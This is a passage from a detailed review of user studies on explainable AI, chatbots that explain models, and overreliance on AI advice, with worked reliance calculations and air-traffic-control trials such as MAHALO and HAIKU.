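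Language models' explanations of themselves can have a similar effect. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Its explanations raised their confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The change in their accuracy ranged from −2 to +6 percentage points, depending on the type of question.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) found that people's ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand matched how well they understood the information it displayed. A designer could use such ratings to choose a readable chart, but not to find out what false conclusions people draw from it.

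### A chatbot compared with a page of answers

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (XAI means explainable AI), tested whether a chatbot improves people's understanding once they can no longer consult it. Forty-two people forecast hourly bicycle rentals, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, with the help of a flawed model. They made decisions as part of their jobs, in fields such as marketing and operations, but were not experts in bicycle rental.

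The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it learned implausible patterns, such as more rentals in strong winds. Graphs showed how much each input, such as temperature or time of day, added to the forecast. Half the participants could also ask a chatbot about the model, while the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers based partly on what people asked in earlier trials.

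Everyone practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and saw the true number of rentals after each one. They then made forecasts for new cases without either aid and without feedback. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it went wrong.

| Measure | Chatbot | Fixed page | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of forecasts | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |
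| Correct on how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Correct on where the model errs | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

The participants' overall average error was 99.3, clearly lower than the model's. None of the differences between the two aids was statistically significant.

Two groups of about 21 people are too small to justify Kruschel and colleagues' expectation that a much larger sample would not change this result substantially. The published statistics are compatible with a true difference in forecasting error from about 10 rentals in the chatbot's favour to about 15 against it, which is a wide range given that the whole improvement on the model was only 21 rentals.

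The participants also made only modest use of the aids, although the paper does not give figures. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of offering people a chatbot than about the effect of using one.

The lack of an unaided group is a bigger problem. Participants knew the model was imperfect, saw its mistakes in practice, and knew from ordinary life that people don't prefer cycling in a gale. They might have beaten the model just as easily without any aid. Kruschel and colleagues say their results can't separate knowledge of the model from common sense or rules of thumb. Their planned full study will include an unaided group and vary the feedback.

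### Learning what an explanation cannot show

People can also read a chart correctly and then infer something it does not show. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi examined this problem in *Explanation Navigator* (September 2026), starting with interviews of nine people with no training in machine learning.

The interviewees saw three explanations of why a model had given a credit applicant a low score: a feature-importance chart, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how the prediction for one case would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same. For the landing tool, it might plot the estimate for one flight against the aircraft's height.

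The interviewers asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a particular input had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could change to get a better score. No single explanation could answer all four questions. The interviewees generally understood what each explanation showed, but when it did not contain the answer, they usually didn't notice and answered from their own assumptions.

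All nine, for example, made the understandable mistake of using the shape or size of the ICE curves to judge which input had mattered most. The landing tool's curve for height might be very steep, but height has done nothing to raise the estimate for an aircraft that is at exactly the right height. Four interviewees also misread the feature-importance chart, taking an input's contribution as a guide to what would happen if that input changed. Even if excess speed added 10 points to the landing tool's estimate, flying 40 knots slower might not lower it, because an aircraft that is too slow may also have to abandon its landing.

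Showing all three explanations together did not reliably help. Interviewees tended to stick with a favourite and either treat the others as confirmation or ignore them. A chatbot that answered each question with the right explanation did not reliably help either. After seeing the feature-importance chart, one person still preferred to judge importance from the ICE curves. The chatbot gave people the right information but did not tell them what was wrong with their inference.

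Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, most of whom had limited knowledge of AI. Each person saw either feature-importance charts or ICE curves. Some had only the chart and a short note about it, others had a chatbot that disclosed the chart's limits, and the rest had the full version, which also showed an explanation that could answer their question.

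The two chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. The researchers then removed the chatbot and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants, with the chart still on the screen. Participants could answer four of these questions from the chart. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Questions answered correctly | Chart alone | Limits disclosed | Limits disclosed and second explanation added |
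|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The published scores for feature importance are slightly inconsistent. People with the chart alone got 67.6 percent of the answerable questions right, and those with the full chatbot got 80.4 percent. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, that implies overall scores of about 44 and 72 percent, but the published overall scores are 49.3 and 76.0 percent. The improvement is about 27 points in both cases.

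With the full chatbot, people became better at telling answerable questions from those whose correct answer was "cannot tell". Their scores on the answerable questions rose by about 13 points for both kinds of chart, and these scores would have fallen if people had just said "cannot tell" more often, whatever the question. The overall score could not have shown this, because someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60 percent, which is better than either group did with the chart alone.

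However, they had learned more about the chart than about the model. Each chart had only three types of unanswerable question, and each type came up twice, so remembering three limits was enough. Nobody had to predict the model's output for a new applicant without a chart. Knowing the limits is still useful, because a controller who knows that a display cannot show how a slower speed would affect a conflict will look for the answer elsewhere.

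The comparison with the chart alone is also biased towards the chatbots, because the researchers had told the chatbot groups to find out what the chart could and could not show, and these groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people who had only the chart. Comparing the two chatbots with each other is fairer, because their users had the same instructions and took about the same time. Adding the second explanation raised scores on the unanswerable questions by 16 points for feature importance and 26 for ICE curves. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast between two explanations makes the limits of the first one clearer.

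No group received a written list of the chart's limits. Such a list might work as well as a conversation, as Kruschel's fixed page seemed to, and it would be easier to certify. The chatbot also made mistakes, choosing a suitable function for only 83 of the 100 questions the researchers checked.

User ratings were misleading here too. People who learned the limits of the feature-importance chart understood it better than those given only the chart, but rated it as less detailed.

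### Experiments in which asking helped

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing whether asking questions teaches people about a model. They asked 200 laypeople, recruited online, to learn how a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Participants first guessed the answers with no help. They then studied practice cases, guessing each time before they saw the model's prediction. One group read a report with all the explanations. The other group clicked on questions in a list and saw the answers one by one in a chat window, so they could choose among the questions but could not write their own. At the end, everyone predicted the model's output for the original cases, without explanations.

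The two groups were about equal at the start, but the question group did better at the end. The published test statistic implies that a random member of the question group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. This is a moderate benefit, but the participants did not notice it, since both groups rated their understanding and confidence about the same.

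Mindlin and colleagues analysed data from only 107 of the 200 participants. They excluded those who failed attention checks, left the study or finished suspiciously fast. They also excluded anyone who justified an answer by citing "work-life balance", a meaningless attribute they had added to the data. Someone who cited it may have been inattentive, but may also have misunderstood the model, and the experiment was meant to measure such misunderstanding.

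The 15 people who improved most asked more questions than the 15 who improved least. They typically began by asking which attributes mattered most, then asked what would happen if one of them changed. Those who improved least more often skipped that overview. Both groups rated the what-if answers as the least useful, although those who improved most had asked for them significantly more often. Keener people may both ask more and learn more, so these results do not prove that the questions caused the learning.

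In a conversation with another person, people can also ask questions that no designer listed in advance. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, let 60 students and staff at a university in Singapore chat about an explanation with what they thought was a computer. A hidden human expert wrote the replies. Another 60 people read the same explanation for 15 minutes, the average length of the chats.

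The explanations concerned models that identify objects in photographs. Some came from Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the model, and others from LIME, which outlines those parts. Before and after the session, participants looked at explanations from three models and chose the model they thought would be most accurate on new images.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the expert with a real chatbot in *Conversational Explanations*, a follow-up from the same research group. They used four explanation methods and divided 60 new people into three groups. One group used a chatbot the researchers had trained to discuss explanations, another used the ordinary model it was based on, and the third read instead.

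| Experiment and type of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, LIME: human expert | 38% | 53% |
| 2023, LIME: reading | 37% | 40% |
| 2023, Grad-CAM: human expert | 82% | 92% |
| 2023, Grad-CAM: reading | 81% | 79% |
| 2025, average of four methods: trained chatbot | 46% | 67% |
| 2025, average of four methods: ordinary model | 46% | 54% |
| 2025, average of four methods: reading | 45% | 47% |

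Guessing would be correct 33 percent of the time. The conversations helped in both experiments, but reading for longer barely did. The 2025 results support the earlier ones, but only five people tried each combination of help and explanation method. The trained chatbot also gave more factually correct answers than the ordinary one, which may be why its users learned more.

People can pass this test without understanding much. Several participants in 2023 thought that Grad-CAM's heatmap showed the animals' body heat, and one asked how the method could measure heat from a picture. Someone who believed this could still choose the best model by picking the one whose heatmap covered the cat. The researchers had also selected images for which the better models had more sensible explanations, so participants didn't have to detect misleading explanations.

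Evidence from other groups is less consistent. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, reports mixed findings on whether interactive explanations improve understanding. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) notes that letting people explore a model does not guarantee they will understand it.

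### What seems to help

The evidence is strongest for correcting false inferences. Both versions of Xuan's chatbot did this, and both improved people's recognition of what a chart could not show. The interviews suggest why extra information alone is often not enough, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes research showing that mistaken beliefs support one another and resist change. A question can reveal such a belief. If a controller asks how much the wind contributed to a conflict warning, and the forecast uses no weather data, the system should first point that out. If it only listed the inputs that did contribute, the controller might assume that the wind's effect was too small to mention.

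Asking questions probably also helps, but only if people actually ask them. In the experiments by Mindlin, Xuan and Zhang, the people who benefited spent the learning period asking questions. In Kruschel's experiment, the chatbot had no detectable benefit, but using it was optional and participants could already see graphs of the whole model. The tasks and tests also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

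Feedback on outcomes may matter as much as either. Chromik's online participants realised how little they understood only when they saw their results, and Kruschel's participants all received feedback before they outperformed the model. None of these experiments compared people with and without feedback.

In a simulator session, a controller could predict what the system will do, watch what it does and, if the prediction was wrong, ask why. Controllers don't have time for this while handling live traffic, but they would bring the improved mental model to their next shift.

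### What laypeople's results can show about operators

People misunderstood explanations in these experiments, and some of the same misunderstandings probably affect operators too. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes the view that even scientists' understanding may not differ much from laypeople's. Xuan and colleagues cite studies in which data scientists misused or misread explanations of models. The 2024 survey reports that experts tend to be more confident in their judgements than online workers, so an operator's confidence is no better a measure of understanding than an online worker's.

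The size of the benefit is much less likely to carry over to operators. In the 2023 experiment by Zhang, Yang and Li, about 45 percent of the questions concerned basic ideas, such as what a deep learning model is or what an explanation method is for. Operators would already know these things from training, so they might learn less from a conversation. Their questions might also be harder to answer.

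Knowledge of the job could help or hurt an operator's understanding of a tool. A pilot would notice if a tool predicted easier landings in stronger tailwinds, as Kruschel's participants could notice the model's odd predictions about wind and bicycles. But a pilot can also think of a plausible reason for almost anything on a display, and may not realise that the reason came from their own experience rather than from the tool.

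Numbers may also cause difficulty. Mindlin and colleagues first tried their method using medical data with 80 computing students, who struggled to remember the numerical thresholds. The main experiment therefore used mostly categorical data, such as occupation. Aviation systems depend heavily on numerical limits, although pilots and controllers have far more practice with them than the students had.

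Finally, the participants took their tests minutes, or at most about an hour, after learning. Operators may need the same knowledge months later, in an emergency. If the Asiana pilot had taken a test right after his autothrottle class, he might well have passed. To find out whether questions and answers have a lasting effect, researchers would have to test operators again weeks later, in a simulator, while they are busy with another task.

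## Trust and reliance on a system that explains itself

Operators who understand a system may still follow it at the wrong times, because reliance also depends on trust and on the pressures of the job. In the standard account of trust, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), operators' beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, trust shapes their intention to use it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since people who trust themselves more than the machine tend to take manual control.

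### Why more trust is not the aim

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system too much and did not intervene when it malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills trusted automation too little and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

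Trust that is right on average can still be wrong in most situations. Suppose a tool proposes a good landing order 95 percent of the time in calm weather but only 60 percent of the time in strong winds. A controller who trusts it equally in both will follow it too readily in the wind and may check it needlessly in the calm. The controller's trust lacks resolution, Lee and See's term for how far trust changes when the system's capability changes. They also want trust to be specific to particular functions and moments. Anna showed this kind of trust when she ordered the aircraft by hand on a windy evening.

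Lee and See first advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They suggest showing how the system has performed in different situations, which would warn the controller about the wind. They also report that a small, unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large, constant one, and that people will use faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. This is another reason to tell operators when a system is likely to fail. Like EASA, they warn that a system that talks like a person can raise false expectations.

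### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

Researchers can express both errors as rates:

overreliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

underreliance = correct recommendations rejected / all correct recommendations

Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice that is right 80 times. The person loses 10 points for following wrong advice and 1 point for rejecting correct advice.

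| | Without dialogue | With dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 80 |
| Overreliance | 40% | 80% |
| Underreliance | 25% | 5% |
| Total cost | 100 | 164 |

With only two possible answers, a person who rejects wrong advice chooses the right answer. The person without dialogue therefore makes 60 + 12 = 72 correct decisions, and the person with dialogue makes 76 + 4 = 80. The dialogue would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy, although it doubles overreliance and raises the total cost by 64 percent.

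With the dialogue, the person makes the more serious error, following wrong advice, eight more times, and the less serious one, rejecting correct advice, 16 fewer times. The dialogue is therefore worthwhile only if following wrong advice does less than twice as much harm as rejecting correct advice. The person with the dialogue is right 80 times, the same as someone who follows every recommendation without reading it.

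The quality of the advice matters as much as the costs. If the advice were right 95 times out of 100 and both rates stayed the same, the total costs would be about 44 without dialogue and 45 with it. A habit of agreeing can therefore do considerable harm if the system is mediocre but almost none if it is very good.

These simple rates overstate how many mistakes the advice causes, because they include some that people would have made anyway. Many researchers therefore ask people for a decision before and after showing the advice, and count only the cases where their first decision differed from the advice.

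Researchers disagree about whether overreliance or underreliance on AI is more common. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call overreliance the most frequent error in experiments. A 2025 review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found underreliance more common, with large differences between settings.

### A dashboard and three chatbots

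He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether conversation about a system's advice improves people's reliance on it. They recruited 306 laypeople online to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts such as income and credit history. Participants decided on each applicant, saw a machine-learning model's recommendation, and decided again. The researchers chose the applicants so that the model was right 70 percent of the time. In a pilot study, people working without the model were right about 60 percent of the time.

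Everyone saw the recommendations, but the five groups of 61 or 62 people received different explanations:

- One group received none.
- A dashboard offered five kinds of explanation under separate tabs, including feature importance, counterfactuals and a what-if tool.
- A button chat gave the same explanations in a conversation, in which people chose questions from buttons and menus.
- An evaluative chat also compared the explanations with the three facts each person had called most important.
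- A language-model chat, built on GPT-4, let people type any question, ran the explanation tools and described the results in its own words.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Button chat | Evaluative chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the advice when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
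| Kept their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time taken | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

All four groups with explanations were significantly more likely than the first group to abandon a right answer for wrong advice, and the language-model chat group was significantly more likely to do so than the dashboard group. Only the button chat significantly increased acceptance of correct advice, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so the individual scores are crude, but the effect went in the same direction in all four groups.

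The results of He and colleagues' study do not support the claim in its abstract that conversation brought better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. People rated their own understanding about the same with the dashboard, the button chat and the evaluative chat. The researchers also compared the facts each person considered most important with the model's feature-importance ranking. The language-model group matched that ranking significantly less well than the other three groups with explanations.

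On the trust questionnaire, people with the dashboard or either of the scripted chats found the system more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. They did not rate it as significantly more reliable or say they trusted it more, and the chats did no better than the dashboard. The dashboard alone halved the share of right answers that people kept, so most of the harm came from the explanations, not the conversation. The language model may have added to the harm, but the researchers ran that group later, outside their preregistered plan.

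### Did people overestimate their understanding?

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, so that people thought they understood the model and followed it too readily. The researchers inferred this illusion from the overreliance and did not measure it.

Some of the data fit the suggestion that explanations give people false confidence. People who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding were less likely to keep a right answer (a correlation of −0.29, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). But people whose priorities really did match the model's were also less likely to keep one, with almost the same correlation (−0.30). If false confidence were the whole problem, people who really understood the model should not have shown this pattern. This evidence is not conclusive, because someone who adopts a model's priorities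 may also adopt its mistakes.

Temperament could explain part of the link, since people with a general tendency to trust automation reported better understanding and also gave up more right answers. The language-model group is also a problem for the theory, because it kept the fewest right answers but tended to report less trust than the other groups given explanations.

Other causes seem at least as likely:

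- Deferring to the model was often sensible. It was right more often than most participants, who earned a 5p bonus for each correct decision and paid no extra penalty for following bad advice.
- The errors were convincing. The model was highly confident in two of its three wrong recommendations, so an accurate account of its reasons would have made a strong case for the wrong answer.
- Some participants asked the language model whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy. If it repeated the recommendation, they may have taken this for a second opinion.
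- People may have tired. The researchers had planned for 30 minutes, and the language-model group took twice that.

An experiment could separate these causes by asking half the participants to explain the model before they make their final decisions. Their confidence and overreliance should both fall if the illusion is the cause, but overreliance might not change if the reasons were simply persuasive.

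### Explanations that make checking easy

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide how much to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

They tested this with 340 people recruited online, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Half the participants also saw its proposed path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

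In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance. In the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced overreliance because tracing a path was far less work than finding one. In further experiments, overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when correct answers earned more money.

The theory explains much of what happened with the loans. Studying a feature-importance chart takes about as much effort as judging the applicant, and the chart cannot show that the recommendation is wrong. In air traffic control, a map of two predicted tracks, labelled with the assumed speeds, would be more like the highlighted path, because a controller who had just told one aircraft to slow down could see at once that the forecast used the old speed.

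However, the maze explanations exposed every error, which few explanations of a machine-learning model will do. People also have to look at the explanations, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found signs that they do not read them closely when the advice confirms their first choice. If so, an explanation is least likely to help when the operator and the system are making the same mistake.

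The format of an explanation can also affect reliance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online received AI advice while making judgements about tutoring. Written reasons significantly increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. By contrast, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that explanations improved people's results on an optimisation task, with no sign of overreliance.

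### Do people and AI do better together?

The newest meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. It compares people working with AI to people alone and, where possible, to AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples.

People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70 percent of people without it. But people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In the same team's 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, the gain was 0.64 and the shortfall was 0.23.

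The gain over people alone was larger when the AI provided an explanation, but as in the worked example, people may simply have followed accurate advice more often. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar link between explanations and outperforming the better of the person or the AI working alone. They warn that these comparisons between studies do not establish causes.

A person who makes fewer correct decisions than someone who follows all the advice may still add something. In the worked example, the person without dialogue makes 72 correct decisions, compared with 80 for someone who follows all the advice. But when errors are weighted by their consequences, the person without dialogue has a total of only 100, compared with 200 for following all the advice. A measure that counts every error equally would miss this difference, which matters in aviation because errors there rarely have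 equally serious consequences.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis, suggests that explanations may need to be combined with feedback on outcomes in order to help. When studies provided both, people and AI together tended to outperform whichever was better alone, but when studies gave explanations without feedback, they tended to do worse. He's participants, who got explanations without feedback, averaged 64.5 percent with a model that was right 70 percent of the time. Feedback lets people learn which explanations accompany wrong answers, which strengthens the case for using it in simulator training.

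### Making people think before they follow advice

Cognitive forcing can mean making people wait for advice or decide for themselves before they see it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the measures also led people to follow less of the correct advice, and people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The measures mainly benefited people who enjoy demanding thinking.

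The method does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. All of He's participants had to decide before they saw the advice, which is a mild form of forcing, yet they still gave up most of their right answers when the advice came with explanations. Controllers can decide first when they are planning the next half hour of arrivals, but not when two aircraft are about to lose separation.

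### Showing evidence for and against

A system can also present the case against its own recommendation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with five groups of 25 high-school graduates recruited online. Each participant judged a language model's answers to eight science and mathematics problems. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, and half the answers were wrong.

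| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People shown the two-sided version accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they rejected a few more correct ones than people shown the one-sided version. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54 and 47 percent amounts to seven judgements and could easily be chance. People found the one-sided arguments helpful 83 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the two-sided ones, so ratings were again a poor guide.

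Another option is to show the evidence without a recommendation. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 laypeople decide whether sets of words contained a given theme, with help from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time. Participants were as accurate with only the evidence as with a recommendation, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9.

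The groups differed in how much evidence they required before saying the theme was there. Recommendations lowered this threshold, and recommendations with explanations lowered it most. People who saw only evidence had about the same threshold as people with no AI help. Benk and Miller treat the shift as a hidden bias, but people without help were very cautious, so a lower threshold is not necessarily worse. In conflict detection, for example, it would mean more false alarms but fewer missed conflicts, which might be a worthwhile trade-off.

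### Uncertainty, warnings and wording

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. One group saw a standing warning to verify the advice, another saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third received guidance without a direct answer.

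The changes reduced overreliance, but people generally used less of the good advice too. The warning improved this balance only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect, and people disliked it. People took significantly longer when the answer was left out. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

A general warning makes people doubt all advice equally, so information about uncertainty is more useful if it separates good advice from bad. Suppose the system in the worked example marks 20 of its 100 recommendations as uncertain, and 12 of those 20 are wrong. A person who rejects the marked recommendations and follows the rest makes 84 correct decisions at a cost of 88, which is better than either column of the table. This works only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and it would fail for the slow aircraft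 that the imaginary conflict tool judged 99 percent safe.

Wording can persuade people without informing them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports a finding that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right from wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that phrases such as "I'm not sure" reduce reliance on a language model's answers. Direct tests of plainer wording are harder to find. In He's experiment, people kept 23 percent of their right answers with a scripted chat that used buttons and 11 percent with a more fluent chat run by a language model, but the chats also differed in the questions people asked and the time they took.

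In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how the content of a response affects reliance by giving 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model. Explanations made people more likely to follow both correct and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so a system that hides contradictions to sound more fluent removes a useful warning.

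For a controller, the equivalent of a source is the time-stamped radar position or instruction behind a forecast. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations and sources each made participants less likely to ask follow-up questions. A system that gives a full, polished explanation at once may therefore discourage operators from asking a question that would have exposed a mistake.

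## Trials with pilots, controllers and other trained operators

Trained operators usually have their own solution to a problem before a system offers one. An experienced controller may reject good advice because they would separate the aircraft differently. People who judge loan applicants in an online study seldom have a settled method of their own, so their behaviour is an uncertain guide to what operators will do.

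### Advice in a controller's own style

MAHALO, a European project that ended in November 2022, investigated whether a machine-learning system should imitate the controller it advises, explain itself, or do both. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The researchers excluded two controllers because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy, with an average of 21 years' experience, and 14 in Sweden, with an average of 17.

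Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts between pairs of aircraft without help. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised software that handled the routine traffic and, once in each run, advised them to turn one of two conflicting aircraft. There were three kinds of advice:

- Personal advice copied the controller's own habits from the earlier session.
- Group advice reflected what the controllers in the study typically did.
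- "Optimal" advice came from a program that ignored their habits and tried to keep the aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

The researchers also varied the explanation. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading. A fuller one added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The fullest also gave reasons in text, including the distance the system aimed to keep between the aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations of advice and explanation in each of two conflicts.

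Controllers could accept the advice, change it or replace it with another instruction. The simulator then paused while they rated how much they agreed with the advice, how closely it matched their own solution and how well they understood it.

| Conflict | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Higher for optimal advice than for personal or group advice |
| Italy, second conflict | With more explanation, agreement rose for group advice and fell for the other two kinds |
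| Sweden, first conflict | Higher for personal and optimal advice than for group advice |
| Sweden, second conflict | Higher for personal and group advice than for optimal advice |

Controllers' acceptance of the advice was just as inconsistent. In the first Italian conflict, they generally accepted optimal advice as it was and slightly altered the rest. In the second Swedish conflict, they generally accepted personal and group advice and altered the optimal advice. The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure, though controllers tended to respond less favourably when they saw more explanation.

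### How similarity and explanation can be confused

The labels on the three kinds of advice were partly misleading. The optimal program aimed for a separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles in Italy but about 10.5 miles in Sweden, so the optimal advice was effectively different in each country. The personal advice was based on six examples per conflict, too few to train a model, so the researchers had to work out each controller's habits themselves. Most controllers' habits were not very consistent. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimal advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was.

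Even with better labels, the effects of similarity and explanation are hard to separate. A controller might prefer to keep aircraft 7 miles apart. If the system also aims for 7 miles, an explanation that includes this figure shows that the two plans match, and agreement should rise. If the system aims for 11 miles, the explanation reveals a difference that the controller might not have noticed from a line on the screen, and agreement should fall. Averaging the two cases would make explanations seem to have no effect, although they changed the response both times.

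When a solution is familiar, controllers may also report understanding why the system chose it, even if they know nothing about how the system works. If every piece of advice in a study came with an explanation, the researchers might attribute the controllers' agreement to the explanation when it came from familiarity.

Westin and colleagues looked for such effects by splitting the controllers in each country in half, according to how close their usual separation was to the optimal program's. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest explanation, the closer half typically left the planned separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by 2.6 miles. In the second Swedish conflict, the closer half typically changed it by 1.1 miles and the other half by 3.2 miles.

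Each half had only seven or nine people. Seven measures, four conflicts and three levels of explanation allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. The paper reports 11 significant differences, one of which went against the pattern. The pattern is a plausible explanation of the mixed results, but it needs a new experiment to test it.

The paper nevertheless concludes that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, however, reports that the direction of the effect varied. It also notes that a good explanation should make people less willing to accept poor advice.

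Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) write in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* that if a system is effective, "transparency is not necessarily required". This goes further than the evidence. Operators most need explanations when it is unclear whether the system is effective, but the MAHALO researchers did not include deliberately wrong advice, so they could not show what controllers lose without an explanation.

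An earlier project, MUFASA, avoided having to model habits by showing 16 controllers disguised replays of their own solutions. They accepted these more often than other advice and responded faster. But they sometimes rejected their own solutions when they believed that automation had produced them, so copying an operator's style perfectly does not guarantee acceptance. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran further simulations with 14 controllers to find out why controllers rejected their own solutions, testing inconsistent habits, bias against the source and the way the display presented the advice.

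### HAIKU's assistants

HAIKU, the project behind Kirwan's requirements, built prototypes to help crews choose a diversion airport, direct a startled pilot's attention and support tower controllers. Licensed pilots and controllers have tried prototypes in simulations. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* reports that the first round of trials, completed by February 2024, covered all six of HAIKU's use cases. It gives no figures for decisions, workload or awareness, so it does not show whether the diversion and startle assistants helped pilots. HAIKU also produced 17 concepts for assistants, most of which probably remained designs.

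*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes the tower assistant in more detail. The assistant proposes the order in which aircraft use a single runway and puts a number on each aircraft's electronic strip, the label that carries the flight's details. If one aircraft is due to take off before another lands, but the arriving aircraft speeds up and closes the gap, the assistant reverses the order and can give the reason on request.

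In the first trial, some participants missed the arrows that marked a change of order, so they would have had no reason to request an explanation. Users also found some levels of explanation unclear.

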